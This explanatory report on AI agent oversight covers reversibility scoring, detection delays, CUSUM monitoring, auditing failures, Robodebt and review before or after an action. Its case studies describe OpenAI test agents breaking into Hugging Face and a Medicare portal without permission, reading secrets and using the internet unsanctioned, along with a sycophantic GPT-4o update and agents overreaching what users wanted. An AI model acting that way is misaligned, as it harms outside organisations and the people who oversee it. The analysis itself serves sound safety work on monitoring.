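Their reversibility ratio is the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. An agent with 15 such tools out of 20 has a ratio of 0.75. Zhai and colleagues conclude that at least a quarter of its actions should be expected to carry an unavoidable cost if the user's instructions change. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. It might look up orders all day and hardly ever send an email, or the reverse. A company should therefore weight each tool in its inventory by how often the agent calls it.

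Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. For each tool, a person records what could reverse its effects. Before the agent acts, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and scores each step:

- An exact inverse scores w, the person's confidence in that entry.
- A step that undoes itself under some condition also scores w if the condition holds, and 0 if it doesn't.
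- Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for what it can't recover, such as a fee.
- An irreversible effect scores 0.

The undo sequence gets the score of its weakest step. Compensation, with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, scores 0.72. If the other steps score 1 and 0.99, the sequence still scores 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.80, so the software refuses the action. Using the lowest score makes sense because one unrecoverable step prevents a full recovery. But the scores are only as reliable as the human estimates behind them, and the software doesn't test whether the undo sequence works.

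Kang and colleagues tried this with six AI models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but one model's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The software had blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process returns and 103 to process exchanges. Customers often want returns and exchanges, so the fact that an action is irreversible may justify a check but not an outright refusal.

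The reversibility scores may not have caused the airline gains either. In a separate test, a version that recognised only exact inverses had none available, so it refused nearly every change, yet it improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues also point out that task scores don't measure how much harm the system prevented.

The three schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi rate it R4, and Kang and colleagues give it 0. The ratings differ because the schemes disagree on whether the reader's knowledge is part of what has to be repaired. A prompt correction repairs most of the damage when an agent emails the wrong delivery date, but almost none when it emails one customer's address to another. A company can distinguish these cases by listing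 fixed messages without personal data separately from free-text messages, although Waghmare and Sufi would keep both at R4.

### Why severity needs its own rating

An action that people can undo may still do serious harm. Suppose an agent cancels a tenant's rent payment by mistake, and the bank sends the money a week later with compensation for the late fee. The payment was recoverable, but the tenant may have spent the week afraid of losing her home. Waghmare and Sufi likewise say that reversibility shouldn't replace a judgement of severity.

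An action's class is more useful if it reflects only what people can restore, with a separate rating for how bad the damage could be, including damage done before anyone repairs it. Nobody can undo a lost week, so a rater could reasonably put the cancelled payment in R4. But nearly every mistake takes up some of somebody's time, and a scale that put them all in R4 would no longer help anyone decide what to check.

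Anthropic's data show how far risk and reversibility can differ. Claude also scored the calls for risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores across groups of similar actions. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, among the riskier groups, though a tool that only reads a record would normally be R0. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, although nobody can unsend them. Anthropic treats these scores as rough comparisons.

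A refund by the shop's agent is in the same class whether it is for $40 or $40,000, but its severity changes with the amount. Reading a record is minor if it holds an order number and serious if it holds a note about a customer's illness. A thank-you email is R4 but low in severity, so the shop might reasonably let the agent send one without approval, even though Waghmare and Sufi's default policy forbids it. The shop should still limit how many the agent can send before someone checks them, because thousands of unwanted emails in a day could get the shop's address blocked as spam.

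## Measuring how long a failure goes unnoticed

With the inventory, a company knows how long it has to undo each kind of mistake. It still has to find out how long its people take to notice one.

### Four delays

Detection latency is the sum of four delays.

| Delay | It ends when | Where to find the time |
|---|---|---|
| Until a visible sign appears | A person or program could notice something unusual | The earliest odd log entry, figure or complaint |
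| Until someone or something looks | A person opens that record, or a monitor raises an alert | Alert times, tickets, records of who opened what |
| Until the sign is understood | Someone recognises that the agent has done harm | Incident notes and staff messages |
| Until it reaches a person who can act | Someone able to stop the agent or begin repair knows about the harm | On-call records, phone and email logs |

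At the clinic, the first wrong dose was in the patient's record the day the agent entered it, but nearly all of the 150 days passed before anyone looked. Knight Capital also had an early sign, in the 97 emails that staff didn't read. When staff did look at the growing positions, they spent much of the 45 minutes trying to understand them. More logging would not have helped the clinic or Knight Capital much.

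The last delay can be zero, as it was for the shop's engineer, who could cut off the agent's access without having to find anyone else. The third delay can seem to be over when it isn't, because people sometimes look at a sign, decide that it is harmless and move on. The delay continues until somebody looks again and recognises the harm.

### Timing past failures

A company can estimate all four delays by reviewing its past failures. Suppose that at 9:00 a.m. on a Friday, the shop's agent starts paying some refunds twice. The total first looks wrong in the day's accounts, which close at midnight. An employee opens them at 9:00 on Monday and works out what has happened by 11:00. She emails the manager who can switch the agent off, and he reads the email at 2:00 p.m.

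The detection latency is 77 hours: 15 until the sign appeared, 57 more until someone looked, two until she understood it, and three until the manager knew. A clearer accounts page might shorten this by an hour, while a check on Saturday morning could shorten it by two days.

These records make a company look quicker to notice failures than it is, because they contain only the failures that somebody found. The bias is worst for recent failures. If a company studies only failures that began in the last 30 days, it can't find a detection time longer than 30 days, even if many other failures from that period are still unnoticed. It should therefore also study failures that began at least six months ago, and search old logs for earlier examples of each mistake it discovers.

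Averages are misleading too. If staff notice nine failures within an hour and the tenth after 30 days, the average is about three days, which is not close to any of the actual times.

### Drills with planted faults

In a drill, the company plants a harmless fault and times the response. This avoids the problem with old records, because the company knows about the fault even if nobody finds it. The shop could add an invented customer to its records, with a log entry for a $400 refund on a $40 order, without moving any money. One person keeps a list of the planted faults, makes sure no other system acts on them, and removes them afterwards. The staff who normally check refunds don't know which day the drill is on.

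The shop can also time the delays separately. It can plant a log entry to measure how long someone takes to look at it, and send a realistic alert straight to the on-call engineer to measure how long she takes to understand it. To time the last delay, a manager can give a reviewer a finished finding on a Saturday night and see how long she takes to reach somebody who can switch the agent off. Restoring data needs separate drills, which a later section covers.

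A written schedule for checking reports is no substitute for a test of how long they wait. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September 2026 to report a security weakness in one of the agency's websites. The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff check once a day, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports. With daily checks, the longest wait should have been about 24 hours, but staff opened the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, more than 35 hours after it was sent. A few test emails sent at awkward hours might have revealed that reports could wait longer than the schedule implied.

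The number of drills limits what a company can conclude from them. If real failures resemble the drills, the chance that the next one takes longer to notice than the slowest of n drills is 1/(n + 1). A company therefore needs 19 drills before it can put that chance at 5%. If staff find all of 20 planted faults, they could still be missing up to about 14% of such faults, at the 95% confidence level. Staff can also only plant faults they have thought of, so a good drill record is weak evidence that they would notice an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

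### How many actions reviewers need to see

In some failures, the agent makes mistakes more often than it used to, but no single mistake stands out. Reviewers have to tell this apart from a run of bad luck. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection: noticing as early as possible that a stream of random results has changed, while keeping false alarms rare.

A standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The company chooses the normal error rate and a higher rate that it wants to catch, then keeps a running score. If these rates are 1% and 2%, the score rises by ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.69, for every wrong action that reviewers find, and falls by ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01, for every correct one. The score never drops below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a set threshold.

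It therefore takes about 68 correct actions to cancel out one mistake. At an error rate of 1%, each mistake comes with 99 correct actions on average, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 2%, each comes with only 49, so the score tends to rise.

When false alarms are rare, the average delay before the alarm is approximately

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

The delay is in reviewed actions, meaning actions that a reviewer has judged right or wrong. γ (gamma) is the average number of reviewed actions between false alarms while nothing has changed. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that each reviewed action gives for the new error rate over the old one. If the error rate rises from p to q,

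D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare enough, no other method with the same false alarm rate has a much shorter worst-case detection delay.

The voucher company's agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour. Suppose reviewers check a random 2% of them, or 20 an hour. Suppose also that the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 reviewed decisions, or about one every three weeks.

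| Rise in error rate | D | Reviewed actions before the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | about 2,350 | about 5 days |
| 1% to 10% | 0.144 | about 64 | about 3 hours |

The smaller rise does more damage. In five days at double the normal rate, the agent makes about 1,175 extra mistakes, which cost $5,900 at $5 a voucher. In three hours at ten times the normal rate, it makes about 290, which cost $1,400. If the company can cancel a voucher for one day after issuing it, it will notice the large rise in time to cancel every bad voucher. By the time it notices the small rise, it will be too late to cancel most of the bad vouchers from those five days.

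Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only modestly, because the formula uses the logarithm of γ. Allowing a false alarm every 1,000 reviewed actions, or about every two days, would cut the company's delay in noticing the small rise by a quarter. Checking five times as many actions at the original threshold would cut the delay from five days to one, but false alarms would come about every four days.

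Five days is a cautious estimate. Setting the threshold at ln(10,000), about 9.2, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 reviewed actions between false alarms, but for this small rise the true average is in the millions. A company that wants one false alarm per 10,000 reviewed actions can set the threshold much lower. A more exact calculation then gives a detection delay of about 700 reviewed actions, or a day and a half, for the rise to 2%, and about 40 for the rise to 10%. The simple formula is useful for planning because it overestimates the delay here and shows what affects it.

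Other simplifications make the estimate too short. If reviewers recognise only half of the mistakes, they see a rise from 0.5% to 1%, and the same formula gives about ten days instead of five. If they can't recognise the damage at all, the score never changes, a problem the next section discusses. Reviewers may also have a backlog, and an alarm on a Saturday night may have to wait for somebody to read it.

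CUSUM is also unsuited to detecting a single disastrous action. Reviewers who check 2% of actions have a 98% chance of missing it, and even if they see it, one mistake barely changes the score.

### Four cases

In four recent cases, the companies or agencies involved have published enough dates to estimate how long the failure went unnoticed. These cases became public because they were serious or embarrassing, so they don't show the typical delay. The first two involve faults in a model's answers rather than harmful actions by an agent, but people still had to notice and understand the signs.

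| Case | Damage | Recognition | Repair | Detection latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | From 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 27–29 April | 3 days |
| Degraded Claude responses | From 5 August 2025 | Late August | 2–18 September | About 3 weeks or more |
| Hugging Face, by the victim | 9–13 July 2026 | By 16 July | Some stolen credentials replaced by 20 July | At most 7 days |
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI | 9–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 19–29 July | 11 days |
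| Medicare portal, by OpenAI | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | Agency notified 10 September | About 54 days |
| Medicare portal, by Services Australia | 19 June 2026 | 15 September | Portal taken offline 15 September | 88 days |

#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

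Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The three days in the table therefore leave out the earlier period when testers had noticed a sign of the problem but hadn't understood it. The rollback restored the old model, but it couldn't undo anything users had done on the new one's advice.

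#### Degraded Claude responses

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The first began on 5 August 2025 and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users began complaining early that month, but staff found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual feedback. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made the first fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, that fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

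A CUSUM calculation shows why a fault affecting 0.8% of requests is hard to detect. If 5% of responses are ordinarily poor and the fault makes another 0.8% poor, reviewers who accept one false alarm per 10,000 reviewed responses would need to check more than 14,000 before noticing the fault. If it made another 16% poor, they would need to check about 60. The 5% is an invented figure, and many of the affected responses were probably still usable, which would make the fault even harder to detect.

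Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, once complaints had become frequent and persistent. The complaints were hard to interpret because the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems. Staff didn't immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change. Anthropic says that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Those rules slowed detection, but users might well want to keep them.

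Anthropic staff fixed the faults in stages from 2 September. On 12 September, the company reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put a fix in place for each. It closed the incident on 17 September, a day before the last fix was due to reach customers who use Claude through Amazon.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but the following spring there were again several small overlapping faults, and users complained for weeks before the company had resolved them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes made in March and April 2026 had each affected a different group of people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the last fix to 20 April.

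#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so it had noticed the intrusion within a week of its start. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

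Both dates matter because Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents. The agents were still doing damage inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. A monitoring tool raised another warning on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced it to agents in a test, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company opened the security incident on 5 July, after a service failed. It resumed the tests on 7 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

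OpenAI recognised what had happened 11 days after the attack and about eight weeks after the signs in late May. Most of those eight weeks belong to the third and fourth delays, because people had looked but either misjudged what they saw or didn't convey its significance to those who could act. Faster alerts alone would not have solved this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also treats the events of late May and 27 June as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

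These signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. A team that stops a test whenever an agent does something odd will have many false alarms, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But pausing an internal test usually causes only a small, temporary disruption, which is a reason to accept more false alarms there than in a service that customers depend on.

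On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, its monitoring tool raised a new alert, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. So an alert shouldn't count as the end of detection latency, and certainly not as the end of response time.

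Repairs took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down most copies of the models by 23 July, but it found and shut down one more on 29 July. Issuing new credentials can make stolen ones useless, but the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and nobody can undo that disclosure.

#### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a Medicare statistics website without permission between about 4:00 and 5:00 a.m. on 19 June 2026, Australian eastern time. It obtained statistics that weren't public and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

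OpenAI found out almost eight weeks later, while searching through billions of past agent runs. Infobae dates the discovery to 11 August, while Information Age says OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, Australian time. Australian officials hadn't noticed the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why its systems didn't detect it.

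OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". The agency took about a day and a half to open the email and four more days to confirm the weakness and take the website offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

The shutdown came 88 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took about 54 days to learn of the intrusion and another 29 to tell the agency, which took between five and six more to act. A faster response couldn't have recovered the copied data, but the weakness stayed open the whole time, and somebody else could have used it. Checking the facts first was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning within a day or two and the details later.

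OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and said it should have handled its response better. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

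A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could shorten the 29 days, but not the 54 before them. To shorten those, OpenAI has to look for incidents sooner. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports.

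## Slow damage that reviewers do not recognise

Faster monitoring helps only if reviewers can tell when an agent's work is harmful. Sometimes they check every action promptly and approve them all without recognising the harm.

When Christiano defined low stakes in 2021, he gave the extreme example of a world with so many safeguards that any big change to its infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision by an AI system matters much there, and people have plenty of time to review each one. He thought AI could still cause enormous trouble in that world if people didn't understand what it was doing, because things would get worse in a thousand small steps.

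A more ordinary hypothetical example is a food importer whose agent translates ingredient lists from Finnish into English. The agent starts leaving out mustard, which can make some people seriously ill. An employee reads every English label on the day the agent writes it, and the packs stay in the warehouse for another week. But he doesn't read Finnish, and a label without mustard looks normal, so he approves it.

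Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, whose 2023 work on auditing supplied the term "concentrated failure", call it an auditing failure when auditors examine bad behaviour and don't recognise it.

Earlier review wouldn't help the importer, because the employee would only approve the same label sooner. He already reads every label, so he can't review more. A CUSUM alarm would never sound.

Keeping copies for longer helps only if something later reveals the fault. If a customer falls ill and the importer traces the illness to a label, staff can use the saved Finnish lists to find the other wrong labels within hours. Keeping copies for 180 days would have helped the clinic only because a pharmacist noticed the wrong doses after 150. A company can also go back to old records once it has a better way of checking them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion by searching past runs.

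### An objection to the repair view

Cases like the importer's are a serious problem for the repair view. Detection latency lasts until somebody recognises the harm, so if nobody ever does, it outlasts every repair window. On that view, the mislabelled food is therefore a concentrated failure, like a single transfer of a company's savings to a fraudster.

The two failures need different remedies. A manager who sees the transfer before it goes out can stop it, so that company needs an earlier check. The importer already has an early check, but its reviewer needs to be somebody who reads Finnish. If the importer is told that its failure is "concentrated" and adds another approval step, it will spend money without making the food any safer. The counting view at least puts the labels and the transfer in different categories.

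The original definitions avoid this problem. Christiano separates the delay before retraining from the developers' ability to judge a decision. His example of a slowly worsening world counts as low-stakes, and he uses it to show that low stakes don't make a situation safe. Greenblatt and Roger say that when a company audits a random sample of actions, low-stakes failures are always auditing failures. Including recognition in the definition of detection combines two things that these researchers keep separate.

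### Two questions

The best reply is to separate two questions again. One is whether a reviewer of the agent's work would recognise the harm, and the other is whether the review would come in time to repair it. The importer's case has four versions, depending on who checks the labels and when.

| | Packs are still in the warehouse | Customers have had the packs for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads Finnish | She corrects the label before anyone eats the food. Keep this check. | She finds the mistake, but somebody may already be ill. Check earlier, or hold the packs until she has finished. |
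| Reviewer reads only English | He approves the wrong label. Find a reviewer who reads Finnish, or test the food for mustard. | He approves the wrong label, and customers have already eaten the food. Change both the reviewer and the timing, and stop using the agent for labels until then. |

Only the top-left version is a diffuse failure. The other three are concentrated, because serious damage can be done before anyone repairs it. That is a good reason not to rely on correcting mistakes afterwards, but the importer has to answer both questions to know what to change.

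A check that is better at recognising damage can be too slow to prevent it. A laboratory test might find mustard that even a careful translator would miss, but if the test takes three weeks and the packs leave after one, the result comes too late. Greenblatt and Roger describe a similar difficulty with several layers of review. A quick check may flag something for a slower, more thorough team, but the damage may be complete before that team reaches a conclusion.

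Some harm is visible only when a reviewer looks at two actions together. Suppose an agent writes one piece of software that records weights in pounds and another that reads them as kilograms. Each piece works as intended, so a reviewer who sees them separately will probably approve both. People who hope to use AI for safety research also worry that reviewers might mistake deliberate sabotage for ordinary poor results.

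Greenblatt and Roger also point out that either kind of improvement would make some failures much easier to catch. In their example, there are ten bad actions, and reviewers have a one-in-five chance of looking at each and a one-in-four chance of recognising it as bad if they do. They therefore have a one-in-twenty chance of catching any particular action. If these chances are independent, the probability that they catch at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

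The chances of catching each mistake may be far from independent, though. An employee who can't read Finnish won't have learned it by the next day. Suppose instead that reviewers have a one-in-four chance of being able to recognise this type of mistake at all, and otherwise miss every example.

| Change to the review | Chance of catching at least one, if recognition is independent each time | Chance if reviewers recognise all or none |
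|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 22% |
| Look at every action | 94% | 25% |
| Recognise every bad action they look at | 89% | 89% |

If reviewers recognise either every fault of a given type or none, doing five times as much reviewing raises the chance by only three percentage points. Before a company pays for more of the same review, it should find out which column describes its reviewers, which it can do by planting several faults of the same type in a drill. Reviewers who find only some of the faults probably need to look at more actions. If they miss every one, they need training, better evidence or a different reviewer.

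### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of small automated decisions that took years to correct. The scheme used simple arithmetic, and the lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says it "was not technically an AI system".

The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains the method. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the income she had reported for a fortnight, the department invited her to show that she hadn't earned the difference. If she couldn't, it demanded that she repay some of her benefits.

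Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 between July and December, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she received benefits from January to June. The system would average her earnings over the full year, at A$500 a fortnight, and count that amount as unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 per person. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) and the National Anti-Corruption Commission show that some officials saw the fault before the scheme started.

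| Date | Who looked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | They advised that debts based on averaging might not comply with the law |
| 2014 | The Department of Human Services | Its analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from debts that staff had calculated by hand |
| Early 2016 | A compliance officer | She told her managers that the process missed information needed to calculate debts |
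| March 2017 | A tribunal | It ruled averaging unlawful in one case, and the department didn't appeal but continued the scheme |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman | The Ombudsman found that the scheme complied with the law |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government's senior legal adviser said that parts of the averaging process did not comply, and the scheme ended in November |

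The 95% figure includes differences of any size, so it doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing. But it shows how an organisation can redo a sample of decisions with a more reliable method to test for harm that its usual reviewers miss.

The Ombudsman's review comes closest to an auditing failure. Investigators cleared the scheme after officials had withheld the 2014 legal advice and then sent it with a false explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Even a skilled reviewer can approve something harmful if the people under review choose which evidence to provide.

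Robodebt is an imperfect example of Christiano's scenario, because the fault was easy to understand. The compliance officer and the tribunal recognised it but couldn't stop the scheme, while several officials who might have stopped it ignored or hid the problem. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. About two-thirds of the scheme's running time came after that point.

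The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended letting independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions and giving frontline staff better ways to report problems. It also called for a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the law professor Terry Carney sees "promising, if untested, potential" in the reformed system for dealing with widespread harm from automated decisions, but argues that the reforms do little about the deeper causes.

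The government could still repair the financial loss. iTnews' *Govt to pay back $721m wrongly raised through robodebt* reports that in 2020 the government promised to repay money collected on 470,000 debts, and estimated the refunds at A$721 million. Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds* dates most of the payments to between July and November 2020, up to five years after the first debts. The agency also reduced unpaid debts to zero. The government could repair the loss this late because it knew whom it had charged and could afford to pay them back. A small company that had already spent the money might not have been able to.

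Class action members also received interest for each day they had been without their money, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. This compensation can't help someone pay a bill that was due three years earlier.

Nobody could repair the worst harm. Some people went hungry or fell into extreme debt, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme. In June 2026, nearly 11 years after the scheme began, a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. By then the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. On the repair view, Robodebt was a concentrated failure, even though it was made up of hundreds of thousands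 of small decisions and the government eventually refunded the money.

### When results take a year

Sometimes people can judge an agent's decision only after they see the result. Christiano accepts that some results will take years, so he asks only that an AI system do as well as an aligned one by the best estimates available at the time. Greenblatt and Roger are more concerned that such delays leave time for very few corrections.

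Imagine a company whose agent chooses how much fertiliser to use on 10,000 wheat fields each spring. In the first year it gets 8% of them wrong, and nobody can tell which until the harvest. If the company corrects the agent after each harvest and halves its error rate each time, the agent makes 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 mistakes over five years, or 1,550 in total. A greenhouse company with a crop that is ready in a month could correct its agent 12 times a year. With the same number of decisions over the five years and the same halving after each correction, its agent would make only about 130 mistakes.

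The wheat company has plenty of data, since it gets 10,000 results from the first harvest alone. But it has to wait another year to learn whether its correction worked, and a change in the weather may make even that result hard to interpret. By then it may have replaced the agent's underlying model, so last year's mistakes may be of little use in predicting the new model's.

An earlier sign can help if it predicts the result well enough. The company could check leaf colour after six weeks and correct the agent then. But extra fertiliser can make leaves greener without producing more grain, so an agent trained on leaf colour might learn to use too much fertiliser. The company should keep comparing the early sign with the harvest, even if it no longer waits for the harvest before correcting the agent.

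The company could also start with fewer fields. If the agent handles 500 fields in the first year, it makes 40 mistakes instead of 800. If the company then expands to all 10,000 fields, the five-year total falls from 1,550 to 790. This assumes that 500 results are enough to halve the error rate, and that the company has another reliable way to choose fertiliser for the other 9,500 fields that first spring.

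## Choosing review before or after an action

If reviewers can recognise an agent's mistakes, the company still has to decide when they should review its actions. They can review an action before it happens (synchronous review) or afterwards (asynchronous review). The company can also use a held effect, where the agent prepares the action and carries on working, but the action has no outside effect until it passes a check or a delay ends.

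Suppose the shop's agent decides to cut the price of a kettle from $40 to $4. Under synchronous review, an employee sees the new price before any customer does, so no kettle sells for $4 unless she approves it. But she may not be able to tell a mistake from a clearance offer, and the agent waits while she decides.

Under asynchronous review, she checks an hour later and finds that the shop has sold 300 of these kettles, when it usually sells five a day. The mistake is now obvious, but the shop has to cancel the orders or give up $36 on each kettle, $10,800 in total.

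With a held effect, the agent changes the price in a private copy of the website and moves on to the next product. The employee sees the page as customers would, with the kettle priced below its replacement filter. This gives her better evidence than a one-line request, though she still has no sales figures. If she refuses the change, the agent may have to redo work that relied on it, such as an advertisement.

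| | Damage before the verdict | Reviewer's evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous review | None from that action | The request and the work so far | Reviewer's time, and the agent's while it waits |
| Asynchronous review | Everything the action does until someone responds | The action and its consequences | Reviewer's time, repairs and any permanent loss |
| Held effect | None outside the company | The finished result, but no outside reaction | Reviewer's time, later delivery and some wasted work |

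*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off among existing safeguards for agents. Early checks can block an effect before it does damage, while later checks can examine more of what the agent did but may come too late. A shop that approves every price beforehand still needs to look at the results, because a price of $38 that should have been $42 might look fine in any preview, and the error might show up only in the month's profits.

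Waiting for approval can also do harm. If a bank's agent detects that someone is using a stolen card, a ten-minute wait gives the thief ten more minutes to use it. The bank can unfreeze a card in seconds, so the agent should freeze it first and let a person review the decision afterwards.

### What approval costs

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each, the work takes eight hours and 20 minutes. An employee who does nothing else for eight hours gets through 960 and leaves 40 for the next day. After 25 working days she is 1,000 actions behind, so each new request waits more than a working day. Requiring approval for only the riskiest 5% cuts the work to 25 minutes a day.

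The agents' waiting time can be much longer. Suppose the employee has other work and takes ten minutes, on average, to get to each request. Agents then wait a combined 175 hours a day if the employee has to approve all 1,000 actions, and eight hours and 45 minutes if the employee has to approve only 50. An idle agent may cost little, but the customer it is serving is also waiting. An agent that asks a question at 6:00 p.m. and gets an answer at 9:00 a.m. has waited 15 hours. With a held effect, only the steps that depend on the effect have to wait.

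A company can save people's time by having another AI system do the synchronous review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for Codex, its programming agent. In the paper's illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can work without asking. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but a second agent reviews them instead, approving 713 and rejecting seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stops to ask the user after the other three. If each request took a person 30 seconds, reviewing all 720 would take six hours, while reviewing those three would take 90 seconds.

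This saves effort safely only if the second agent judges the 713 correctly. In tests on artificial cases, it rejected 90.3% of Codex's overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement that depends partly on what people can undo. The agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files in the project folder without one, because people can review those edits later through version control. An AI check examines most other actions, including commands and web requests, before they run. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but missed 17% of a small sample of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful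 human review on high-stakes systems.

### Approving out of habit

People don't always review an agent's actions carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove people have stopped reading them. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they look at plans more closely.

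Anthropic tested how well people review permission requests by giving 1,053 paid testers a programming task. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

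The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). A person approving requests one at a time would therefore have added almost nothing to the automated check.

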